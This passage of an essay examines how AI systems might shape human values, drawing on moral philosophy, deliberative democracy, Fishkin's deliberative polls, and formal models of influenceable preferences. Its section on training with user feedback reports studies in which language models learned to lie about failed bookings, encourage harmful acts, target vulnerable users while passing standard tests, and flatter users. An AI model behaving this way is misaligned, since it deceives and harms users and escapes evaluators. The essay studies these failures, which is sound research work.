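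Constructivists hold that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure of practical reasoning. Kantian constructivists think this procedure binds every rational agent, so they could condemn the third generation whatever those people value, as long as someone can show that neglecting the old conflicts with rationality. Humean constructivists start from the values people already have, so they can call the change a mistake only if the third generation's other commitments, consistently worked out, imply that families should visit. If those commitments have also changed and no longer imply this, Humeans have no basis for calling the change a mistake.

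Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or society. On this view, the change is a mistake by the first generation's standards and acceptable by the third's, and there is no further standard to choose between them. Relativists can still condemn the change by their own standards and point out factual errors. If families stopped visiting because they believed the old didn't mind, but the old minded terribly, a relativist can call that a mistake as readily as a realist can.

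Yudkowsky's theory is hard to classify as moral realism or anti-realism. According to Arbital, a pill that made murder seem right wouldn't make it right, because what a speaker means by "right" depends on her actual mind when she speaks. We can therefore truly say that the third generation is doing wrong. But its members' own minds fix what they mean by the word, so they can say the same of us, and it will be true in their sense. Arbital counts the theory as a kind of moral realism because there is a fact about what each speaker's "right" refers to. Carlsmith treats Yudkowsky as an anti-realist, presumably because that fact depends on someone's attitudes. Carlsmith's label seems more useful for asking which generation is mistaken.

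### Power over later generations

C. S. Lewis thought that, without moral realism, anyone who shaped the values of later generations would become a tyrant. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that every increase in humanity's power over nature gives some people power over others and earlier generations power over later ones. He imagined an age that could make its descendants whatever it pleased. Those descendants might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how the machines would be used. Even in that age, a few hundred "conditioners" would hold the power. In the earlier role-model illustration, the conditioners would be the people who chose r, the probability that a child who copies the AI acquires a given trait.

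Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they were once bound by the morality they taught, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". A Roman father who believed it was noble to die for his country passed on what he took to be the truth. If he taught this only because it was useful for sons to believe it, he was more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis's conditioners no longer believe in an objective morality, so they have only their own wishes to go by.

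Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, because he thinks advanced AI could put people alive today in something like the conditioners' position. But he points out that an unwelcome consequence of anti-realism is no evidence that anti-realism is false. He also thinks Lewis confuses changing a person's values with affecting which people come to exist. Rewiring Alice's brain without her consent, so that she loves joy instead of paperclips, overrides what she wants, but causing the birth of Bob, who will love joy and be glad to exist, doesn't override anyone in the same way. Bob is also no less free because someone chose him, since he reasons and acts on his own values just as he would if chance had produced them.

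This is a convincing answer to the charge that shaping the future always enslaves it. It helps less with living people, who are the people AI systems talk to. Carlsmith accepts that a young child is somewhere between a lump of clay and a finished agent, and that adults remain partly clay. He thinks an anti-realist can still care about whether people consented to an influence, understood it and could have walked away. He also concedes that a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might be a tyrant, even though he would not have altered anyone's existing values. But declining to influence the future leaves its values to chance or to other people, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think that either is always better. Lewis's argument remains strong only as a case against letting a small group make such choices quickly and irrevocably.

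### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to give people time to work out what they want. He observes that competition changes people by rewarding them for adopting whichever ideology spreads best and relying on whichever AI is available first, even if they wouldn't choose either on reflection. Rivals could agree to stop competing while they deliberate, but this would mean halting much economic development as well as war. Christiano suggests that they instead compete through AI systems, which would earn money for them and keep them safe while they deliberate. Afterwards, they would tell the systems what to do with the resources. If this worked, people's eventual values would depend much less on what had helped them win.

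Persuasion doesn't belong clearly to either side of the division, because people need to talk to each other to deliberate, and they can use the same conversations to manipulate one another. Christiano says that building AI systems that do what their owners intend wouldn't solve this problem, and he doubts there is a clean solution.

Wei Dai, whose writing influenced the proposal, questions whether people would deliberate well without competition. Societies may reason well mainly because those that reasoned badly lost out, in which case sheltered communities might drift into error and stay there. Christiano agrees that competition acts as a sanity check and finds losing it frightening, but he still favours the separation. Dai guesses that bad deliberation will destroy well over half of the potential value of humanity's future. Christiano guesses that about 10 per cent will be lost to failures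 that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. Neither has much evidence for his guess. Christiano worries most that people will use AI to lock in a poor view before they have had time to reconsider it, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

The proposal also requires the AI systems to keep serving people who no longer contribute to the competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that people have influence partly because firms and governments need them. During Christiano's long deliberation that need would be gone, and people's only protection would be that the systems still followed instructions.

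## What makes deliberation genuine

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano disagree about how well people would deliberate without competition, and their disagreement assumes some standard for deliberating well. The argument's fourth premise also depends on that standard, because it contrasts consent gained by changing people with consent reached through deliberation.

When people deliberate, they exchange reasons about what to do, and each of them might turn out to be wrong. Suppose residents of the invented town meet to discuss the four-storey blocks. If those near the station accept the blocks in return for a playground, they are bargaining, and neither side has to think the other is right. If everyone votes without talking first, the vote just adds up their existing preferences. A campaigner who goes door to door may offer good reasons, but he is there to persuade and doesn't expect residents to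 change his own mind. Members of a therapy group may speak more frankly than any of these people, but they meet to help one another and have nothing to decide. Real meetings usually mix several of these activities.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a related distinction between communicative and strategic action in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, a speaker tries to reach an understanding with the listener. If she says that the town ought to build flats because they would lower rents, she implies that her claim about rents is true, that her proposal is right and that she means what she says. The listener can challenge any of this, and she then owes him reasons. In strategic action, the speaker uses whatever works to get the response she wants. A developer does this openly when he threatens to take his money elsewhere, and covertly when he praises a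 resident's taste so that she will sign his petition.

Covert strategic action usually fails if the speaker announces it. Saying "I'm praising your taste so that you'll sign" undermines the praise, but saying "I'm showing you these rent figures because I hope they'll change your mind" doesn't undermine the figures. So a person can want agreement and still act communicatively, provided she seeks it through reasons the listener is free to reject. A language model may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, but developers who train it on approval select its words for their effect on raters, which is closer to strategic action even if nobody means to deceive anyone.

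### From an ideal to a list of conditions

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen built an account of democratic legitimacy on similar ideas. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), he argues that a decision is legitimate exactly when people who reasoned together freely, as equals, could agree to it. In his ideal procedure, no prior authority limits which proposals people may consider. They must give reasons, and they expect those reasons, rather than their power, to decide which proposals are adopted. Anyone can add to the agenda, propose solutions and criticise them, and nobody's wealth or position affects their chance to contribute. The participants look for reasons that would persuade everyone, but they may not find any, in which case they vote.

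For Cohen, a policy that fits what citizens want is not enough unless they also chose it through deliberation. He requires that people be able to see that the terms they live under came from their own deliberation, and he even accepts that a proposal may fail because nobody defended it well, although somebody could have. The word "could" in his principle seems to let a council skip the meeting and have software predict what residents would agree to, but this requirement rules that out.

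Cohen's ideal of deliberation assumes away inequalities of power found in real meetings. In a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he observes that firms that can move their investment cheaply are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning with workers about labour standards. A developer who can build in the next town has the same advantage over residents.

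In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) argues that adding up preferences can't replace discussion. Shoppers may buy what they like so long as their choices affect only themselves, but a voter's choice affects other people, who can object if it rests on spite or on resignation to what is available. In a forum, people have to argue in public, and Elster reconstructs Habermas's case for this in two steps. First, people can't defend a policy in public by saying only that it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good. Second, people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it.

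Elster sympathises with this view but doubts that it is so simple. People who come to believe what they profess only to feel less hypocritical haven't formed their new preferences autonomously. A group may also sincerely believe whichever economic theory implies that what benefits the group benefits everyone. And unanimity can come from conformity, so he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. By that reasoning, it is mildly reassuring that 30 per cent of the invented town still did not approve in the fifth round.

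Jane Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that self-interest and conflicting interests have a legitimate place in deliberation. For example, a tenant who says she will have to move if her rent goes up is talking about herself, but the other participants need that information.

These accounts suggest five conditions for genuine deliberation:

1. Participants give reasons for and against proposals.
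2. They can answer one another, and an answer can change anyone's view.
3. Money, rank and threats do not decide the outcome.
4. Continued disagreement is a permitted result.
5. Participants can question the agenda, including the options on offer and the wording of the question.

An exchange can meet each condition more or less fully. Permitting disagreement is compatible with Cohen's search for reasons that everyone could accept, as long as nobody treats a failure to agree as a problem to fix. The housing consultation meets the conditions poorly. The council wanted agreement from the start, and although residents wrote down their objections, they responded to the system instead of to one another.

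### A weekend in Dallas

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had good conditions for considering it. Organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to deliberate, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions but didn't attend.

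Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, each with a trained moderator. Advisers with opposing views had checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against 47 proposals. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Participants rated the proposals in confidential questionnaires, so nobody had to reach a consensus or declare a position.

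Republicans and Democrats started out sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent over the weekend. Republican support for continuing to protect people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 per cent, while Democratic support rose from 89 to 95. The control group's views hardly changed.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, and they followed participants for more than a year. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the average score on the disputed immigration proposals fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. Views on the economy moved to the right, from 4.26 to 4.79, and then fell back to 4.34. Compared with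 changes in the control group, the effect on policy attitudes does not seem to have lasted.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that memories fade. This reply is reasonable if a government wants advice that month, but it is less helpful for judging whether deliberation changed what people value, since a value is a lasting commitment.

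### Whether deliberation reveals values or forms them

Cohen thinks that deliberation forms preferences, whereas a poll meant to show what the public would "really" think sounds like a way to uncover views people already hold. He imagines someone who wants to be richer no matter what. That desire gives other people no reason to support his proposals, so if he is committed to reasoning with them, he may come to want only as much wealth as they could accept.

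Cohen considers this change compatible with autonomy because reasoning produced it. But he doesn't think reasoning is always enough. He describes Stoic slaves who deliberately train themselves to want what slavery allows, to spare themselves frustration. They reason carefully, unlike the fox in Elster's sour grapes example, but their lack of alternatives determines their conclusion. On this view, deliberation can legitimately form values only where people have real alternatives and the standing to use them.

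The Dallas results fit neither picture well. If the weekend uncovered settled values, it is odd that opinions drifted back, unless the election campaign obscured those values again. If it formed new values, they didn't last. A Republican who dropped his support for admitting fewer refugees may have learned something about how officials screen them and applied an old value to a new belief. He may also have come to care more about refugees for a while. We can't tell which of these happened from a questionnaire about policies.

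People probably often work out some of their values during deliberation. A resident who has never had to weigh cheap housing against keeping an old street has no ranking of the two to reveal. When a neighbour asks her which matters more, she has to work one out from commitments she already has. A good conversation among neighbours therefore helps to form their values, so it is no objection to an AI mediator (a system that works between people in a deliberation) that it does the same. Whether the deliberation is genuine depends on how those values are formed.

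Discussion seems to add something beyond information. Colorado Politics (2026) quotes Fishkin as saying that people who truly deliberate also judge the merits of competing arguments. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls that tested parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### Two ways to measure quality

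Opinion change is a poor measure of how well people deliberated, since a good advertisement changes opinions too. In 2003, Steenbergen, Bächtiger, Spörndli and Steiner published the Discourse Quality Index, which draws on Habermas and was first meant for parliamentary debates. Coders read a transcript and score each speech that makes a demand. They record whether the speaker could talk without interruption, how fully she justified the demand and whether she appealed to the common good or to a group's interests. They also score her respect for other groups and for opposing arguments, and whether she offered a compromise. A speaker who says only "Build the flats" gets nothing for justification, but she would score higher if she added that a larger supply would bring down rents so that nurses could live there.

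The index measures what people say, so it can miss whether anyone listened. It leaves out sincerity because coders can't observe it. A fluent speaker can score well with false claims, and a language model could easily write speeches that score highly.

The Deliberative Reason Index, which Niemeyer and colleagues presented in 2024, relies on participants' own judgements instead. Participants rate a set of statements about the issue, which cover both beliefs and values, and then rank the policy options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings agree, r, and how closely their rankings agree, p. Both are correlations between −1 and 1. The pair's inconsistency is

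d = |r − p| / √2

and the smaller these distances are across the group, the higher the index. Suppose two residents share most of their beliefs and values about housing (r = 0.8) but rank the plans very differently (p = 0.1). Then d is about 0.49. If they talk and discover that they want much the same plan, so that p rises to 0.7, d falls to 0.07. A pair who disagree about both the considerations and the plans also count as consistent, so a group needn't reach consensus to score well. Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums and found that it rose in the large majority.

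But people can be consistent for bad reasons. If a one-sided speaker gave everyone in the room the same false belief and the same favourite plan, r and p would rise together and the index could improve. The index also depends on which statements the researchers chose. A transcript might show that the speaker was one-sided, which is a reason to use both measures. However, neither measure records who set the agenda.

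### The critics

Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarisation" predicts that people who lean the same way will lean further after talking to each other, because they hear more arguments for their own side and adjust their views to compare well with the rest of the group. In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups with others from their own city. The discussions made both sets of people more extreme and moved their views further apart.

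Fishkin and colleagues reply that design can counteract both causes. In Dallas, organisers mixed the groups, balanced the arguments and kept final opinions confidential. The narrower gaps between the parties support this reply, but a gap can narrow without both parties becoming more moderate. The share of Democrats who opposed admitting fewer refugees rose from 58 to 75 per cent, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. Fishkin and colleagues also concede Sunstein's point about everyday conversation, where people mostly talk to those who share their politics.

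In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders argued that some people get a better hearing because of who they are. She cited research on American juries, which found that men talked more than women and that higher-status jurors were more likely to lead. She preferred testimony, in which people describe their own situation without first having to present it as a common concern. Iris Marion Young thought the usual norms of deliberation favour people trained to speak calmly and in general terms. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as well.

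Defenders of deliberation have largely accepted Young's correction, and some later versions of the Discourse Quality Index take account of stories. Sanders's objection is harder to answer, because a moderator can give a cleaner and a barrister five minutes each but can't make the other participants take them equally seriously.

Chantal Mouffe rejects the goal of rational consensus. She holds that every consensus reflects some balance of power and excludes somebody, and that people who believe they have reached a rational agreement will regard anyone who still objects as unreasonable. She thinks democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who keep fighting but accept each other's right to do so. Deliberation that can end in disagreement meets part of this criticism, and deliberative polls don't require agreement at all. Mouffe also wants adversaries to share a commitment to liberty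 and equality, so her view is closer to Cohen's than it sounds. Her criticism is still a good reason to be wary of a town that counts every rise in approval as progress.

### What real deliberation achieves

The Dallas event came close to meeting several of the conditions, but participants had little control over the agenda. The organisers chose the 47 proposals and the five topics, drawing the topics largely from an earlier survey of what the public wanted candidates to discuss. Participants could question the experts but couldn't replace the proposals. Because their conclusions weren't binding, powerful people had less reason to interfere, but participants also had less reason to moderate their aims. Cohen expects people to do so partly because they know the result will govern what happens next.

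Ordinary politics falls much further short of the ideal. Party leaders discipline legislators who stray, and most voters have little reason to study an issue because each is one voice among millions. So it would be unfair to fault AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine for missing an ideal that no parliament meets. In the invented town, the realistic alternative to an AI mediator may be a hearing where the same few people speak.

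Comparison with actual practice is also difficult, because meeting more of an ideal's conditions doesn't always bring a better result when others remain unmet. Elster takes this point from the economic theory of the second best. A system that lets every resident submit an objection in her own language gives more people a chance to offer reasons, but if residents then stop answering one another, the town may have replaced a small deliberation with a large survey. Comparing an AI system with the hearing on each condition separately is therefore safer than asking which is closer to the ideal overall.

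### Deliberation as training

People may also gain something from deliberating that an efficient substitute wouldn't give them. Alexis de Tocqueville compared American town meetings to primary schools, and John Stuart Mill thought that serving on a jury taught people to weigh interests other than their own. A recent version of this argument comes from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that assemblies exercise seven capacities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It claims that these capacities, like muscles, grow with use and weaken without it.

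If that is right, a tool could produce a better recommendation and still leave citizens worse at making the next one. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest testing for this by taking the tool away and seeing whether people can still do the task, as people trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. They expect participants to lose almost no skill by using transcription and translation tools, and worry far more about software that draws a group's conclusions for it. But they acknowledge that few of these tools have been tested this way, so they mostly reason about the likely effects.

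There is some evidence that taking part in deliberation has lasting effects. Fishkin and colleagues found that a year after the Dallas event, participants differed significantly from the control group in their voting intentions and actual voting behaviour. They attribute this to greater political engagement, which seems to have outlasted the changes in opinion. They also cite Gastil and colleagues, who found striking effects on turnout among people who had served on juries that reached a verdict.

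This supports the claim that deliberation can make people more active citizens. It is much weaker evidence that they become better at deliberating, because someone can vote more often without listening more carefully. A direct test would put former participants and similar people who had never taken part into a discussion of a new issue, then compare how the two groups reason and respond. It would also have to account for selection, since people willing to spend a long weekend on politics may have been unusually ready to become more engaged.

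Elster thinks that politics educates people only as a by-product, while they are seriously trying to achieve something else. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from the struggle because they believed they might win. If a council let software make its decisions and kept holding public meetings only to educate residents, the residents would probably stop coming.

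## When a system optimises for consent

The council in the invented town asked for the residents' consent in every round and eventually got it. That leaves it in a more confusing position than a council that let software make its decisions, because that council would know it lacked the residents' consent.

Consent makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong. A surgeon who operates without it commits an assault, however well the operation goes. For consent to be valid, medical ethics usually requires that the patient has the relevant information, is free to refuse and is competent to decide. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp distinguish a patient's own authorisation of a treatment from a signature that satisfies the hospital's rules. A patient who signs the consent form thinking it is an insurance document may satisfy those rules without authorising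 the treatment.

The housing system could likewise formally meet all three conditions while choosing information to win residents' approval. Suppose there are twenty true and relevant facts about the four-storey blocks, and a resident will read only five. A system that learns which five raise approval can inform her without saying anything false, by showing her those five and putting the other fifteen in an appendix.

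She is also free to refuse, but each refusal brings another draft and another conversation until she accepts. Suppose she dislikes the plan throughout but has a one in five chance of approving it each evening, perhaps because she wants to get to dinner. The chance that she approves within five evenings is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The approval rate among residents also rises when objectors give up altogether. If 40 people in 100 approve and half of the 60 objectors stop answering, approval among those who remain is 57 per cent.

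The residents are all competent adults. But people judge better at some times than at others, and the system may find that approval is higher late in the evening, or among people who ask it what they ought to think. People who defer to the system in this way haven't really made the decision themselves, even though they are competent to make it.

### Other ways of getting a yes

Optimised consent results when a process keeps whatever raises agreement, whether it improves the plan or makes residents more pliable. If the council had let the system redraft the text but not talk to anyone, the system would still have selected for approval, but with fewer ways to change the residents.

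Coercion works by attaching a penalty to refusal. A landlord who threatens to evict a tenant unless she signs a petition gets her signature without changing her values, and she knows why she signed. A nudge changes how a choice is presented while leaving the options and incentives much the same, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. A system that optimises for consent may well learn to use nudges because they work, whether or not the people nudged would judge themselves better off. In an ordinary compromise, the proposal changes. A resident who accepts the blocks in return for a playground can still dislike the blocks, and she can say what she gave up.

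The nearest historical ideas come from the study of propaganda. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had written leaflets for the army in the First World War, described the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that citizens act on simplified pictures of a world too large to know firsthand, so whoever supplies the pictures can influence what they agree to. He thought manufacturing consent was an old practice that psychology and mass communication were greatly improving. He wanted governments to rely more on independent experts.

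Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, was much more enthusiastic. His essay *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) advised campaigners to study the public, adjust their goals to what they found, and plan their themes and timing. He considered this part of democracy, since everyone is free to persuade. In 1929, while working for a tobacco company, he had arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade and promoted their cigarettes as "torches of freedom". The campaign linked an existing wish for equality to a new product.

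Optimising for consent doesn't require someone like Bernays, who had a client and knew what he wanted the public to accept. *Manufacturing Consent* (Herman and Chomsky, 1988) described something closer to it. The book argued that ownership, advertising and reporters' reliance on official sources led American news to favour the powerful without central direction. In the invented town, the council wants housing, the company that built the system wants a satisfied client, and its engineers want a higher score. If messages sent late in the evening get more approval, the system will send more of them without any of these people having to know.

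It is therefore more useful to ask who chose approval as the target, and who could have checked what was raising it, than to ask who meant to manipulate the residents. Approval may have risen for an innocent reason, since improving the plan is often a good way to get it approved. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) extends the problem of endogenous preferences to AI systems that satisfy wants they helped to create.

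### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually model this kind of task as a Markov decision process. The model contains the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is supposed to represent what a person wants, and the system's actions cannot change it.

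Micah Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add a "cognitive state", θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge events. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and the score for a step, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on which θ is used to judge it. If no single policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, someone must decide which θ to judge by before the model can determine what the system should do.

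In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing one would make him a believer who wants more. The first theory scores −100, because Bob judges it by the values he had before seeing it, and each later one scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is zero after the second theory and positive from the third onwards.

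The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose the housing system works with a resident over five periods. It can serve her by fitting its plans to what she already cares about, or shape her by changing what she cares about. Serving scores 0.6 a period by her old values and 0.1 by the new values she might acquire. Shaping scores 0.2 a period by her old values and 1.0 by the new ones, and it changes her values after the first period.

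| Values used to judge all five periods | Serve | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at the time | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Her old values | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The new values | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Shaping scores 4.2 in the first row because one period at 0.2 is followed by four at 1.0. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that count clicks come closest to this way of scoring. A reward model trained once and then left alone is more like the second row. Standard training on human ratings is closer to the third. People rate an answer after it has affected them, so this training scores each policy by the values they end up with. Serving then scores 3.0 because it leaves the old values in place, which is still below shaping's 5.0.

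A system that optimises for people's old values may hold them to commitments they would have outgrown, and it may still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his initial wishes will push him into poetry, and living as a poet will make him hate it.

The numbers also don't measure whether an influence is legitimate. Suppose "serve" means playing a teenager the pop songs she already likes and "shape" means teaching her the violin. The table could stay the same, yet most people wouldn't object to shaping. Legitimacy depends on how the change comes about and which standpoint should be used to judge it, and both are assumptions in the model.

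### Why a unanimous vote favours doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that avoids choosing between standpoints. The system may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could reach. Suppose leaving the resident alone would score 0.5 a period by her old values and 0.3 by the new ones, for totals of 2.5 and 1.5. Serving passes by the old values, with 3.0, but fails by the new ones, with 0.5. Shaping fails by the old values. Doing nothing always passes, since it is being compared with itself, and here it is the only policy that does. Each further set of values she could reach may rule out more policies, so the more open to influence people are, the less the rule allows.

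The veto on serving is odd because it comes from values that the resident doesn't hold and, in the example, would acquire only if the system shaped her. A narrower rule could count only the values she would have under the proposed policy or without the system. That rule would allow serving, but it would still forbid violin lessons for a teenager whose present values score them badly.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule may be too conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran reply that the rule becomes trivial unless someone adds a view about which changes count as improvements. They seem right. In a town without the system, rents, newspapers and public hearings can still change what residents value, so doing nothing isn't neutral either.

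### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran would instead let a system pursue people's well-being within five limits on how it changes them. One of these, inner coherence, is meant to stop a system from setting a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against one another. A developer would have to measure what the person would choose based on each of these alone, and how far those choices diverge over time. A system could meet this limit badly, by weakening whichever value was causing the conflict. Another of the five, reflective endorsement, is the limit discussed earlier on how dissatisfied people are with their final preferences.

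Bounded influence limits how far people's preferences may move from where they would otherwise have gone. The council would need to estimate how residents' views would have developed without the system, and could use a control group like the one in the Dallas study. It would also need to choose a fair comparison, which Kanwal and Tran suggest might be a human tutor in the case of a tutoring system. Their formula compares expected preferences, so it can miss influence that averages out. Suppose a resident would have stayed at 5 on a ten-point scale, but the system's choice of which argument comes first is equally likely to move her to 2 or to 8. Her expected position is still 5, so the formula registers no influence.

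Under epistemic integrity, a system must not add to the factual errors behind people's preferences. To check this, a developer needs a list of the relevant beliefs and good evidence about each. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran mention the Brier score, which squares the difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If rents fall, a resident who put the chance of that at 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who put it at 70 per cent scores 0.09. The rule covers only factual errors, so a system could follow it and still use accurate rent figures to draw a resident's attention away from the street.

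The fifth limit is that a system should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran offer no formula for this, but they refer to an existing measure of how strongly a person's actions affect which future states they can reach. Building one block and voting again before building the others would score higher on this measure than building them all at once.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measures, tolerances and baseline open, and present the five as one possible set. All five depend on preferences and beliefs that nobody can observe directly, and asking people about these can change the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared paths for a vehicle. Rewording the question significantly shifted their choices, though not towards the pattern the researchers intended.

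### What training on user feedback has produced

The formal model shows that a system can have an incentive to change people, but not that training will teach it to act on that incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to simulated users, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly retrained it on those ratings, without instructing it to manipulate anyone.

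Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the original model stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted it to.

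The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users exploitable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were also language models, which the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour. It therefore shows that training can find this tendency in users when it exists, but not how common it is among people. The simulated users also had no lasting values, so the model won approval without changing anyone's values. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about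 factual and coding questions.

That work used old models, but later evidence from deployed systems is similar. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025, its early assessment was that a new thumbs-up signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the changes were released together, we can't tell from the incident how much user feedback contributed.

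In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or script a personal decision. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The researchers also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not reliably discourage this behaviour.

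This is the best evidence here that, in ordinary use, people can approve of an interaction without being self-directed in it. But it covers only people who chose to leave a rating, and the researchers mostly couldn't see what happened to users afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings may reflect a robust wish to defer. Someone who is glad to have a difficult message written for them may fully understand what they are handing over.

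Other research casts doubt on whether training on ratings is the main cause of sycophancy. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training and found that they were already sycophantic before training on human preferences began, with scores at least 92 per cent as high as they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

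Developers who want to prevent flattery will therefore also have to look at the text and example answers they use earlier in training. But Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed collections of ranked answers, whereas the council's system would learn from the people it was talking to. A model needs some information about a person to exploit their weaknesses, and it usually has none when a paid stranger rates its answers.

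### Whether short horizons weaken the incentive

Changing someone's values usually takes time, so a system gains from the change only if its training counts what happens later. In the five-period example, serving scores 0.6 and shaping 0.2 if training counts one period. With two periods both score 1.2, and with three, shaping scores 2.2 and serving 1.8. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases, influencing someone becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon if the average reward afterwards is higher than the best average without influence. A developer who rewards each answer separately can therefore remove the incentive for slow campaigns that give up early reward to change what people value.

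This is a good reply to the fear that today's chatbots are cultivating their users over months, but it doesn't cover influence that works immediately. If the resident's values change during a conversation and she rates it at the end, shaping scores higher in a single period, by 1.0 to 0.6. Williams and colleagues found manipulation in conversations of only one or two turns. They also tried horizons of up to ten, and harm did not increase significantly, but training was so unstable that this result is weak evidence about what better methods would do.

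Short horizons can also hide the harm done by bad influence. Clickbait raises a reader's interest today but lowers their trust later, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should penalise flattery that users tire of, but it also rewards any influence that leaves them lastingly satisfied, as shaping does in the example.

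Repeated retraining can produce some of the effects of a long horizon even if each round scores only single answers. The people who rate a new version have already been talking to the previous one, and if that changed what they like, their ratings will favour more of the same. Retraining wouldn't help Bob, whose feedback would train the new reward model to favour more conspiracy theories.

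## AI mediators and delegates in group deliberation

Google DeepMind trained its AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to write statements that groups of people would endorse, so it is the closest real counterpart to the invented town's housing system. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The machine drafts and revises statements but doesn't chat with participants, so it has fewer ways to change them than the housing system.

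### From private opinions to a group statement

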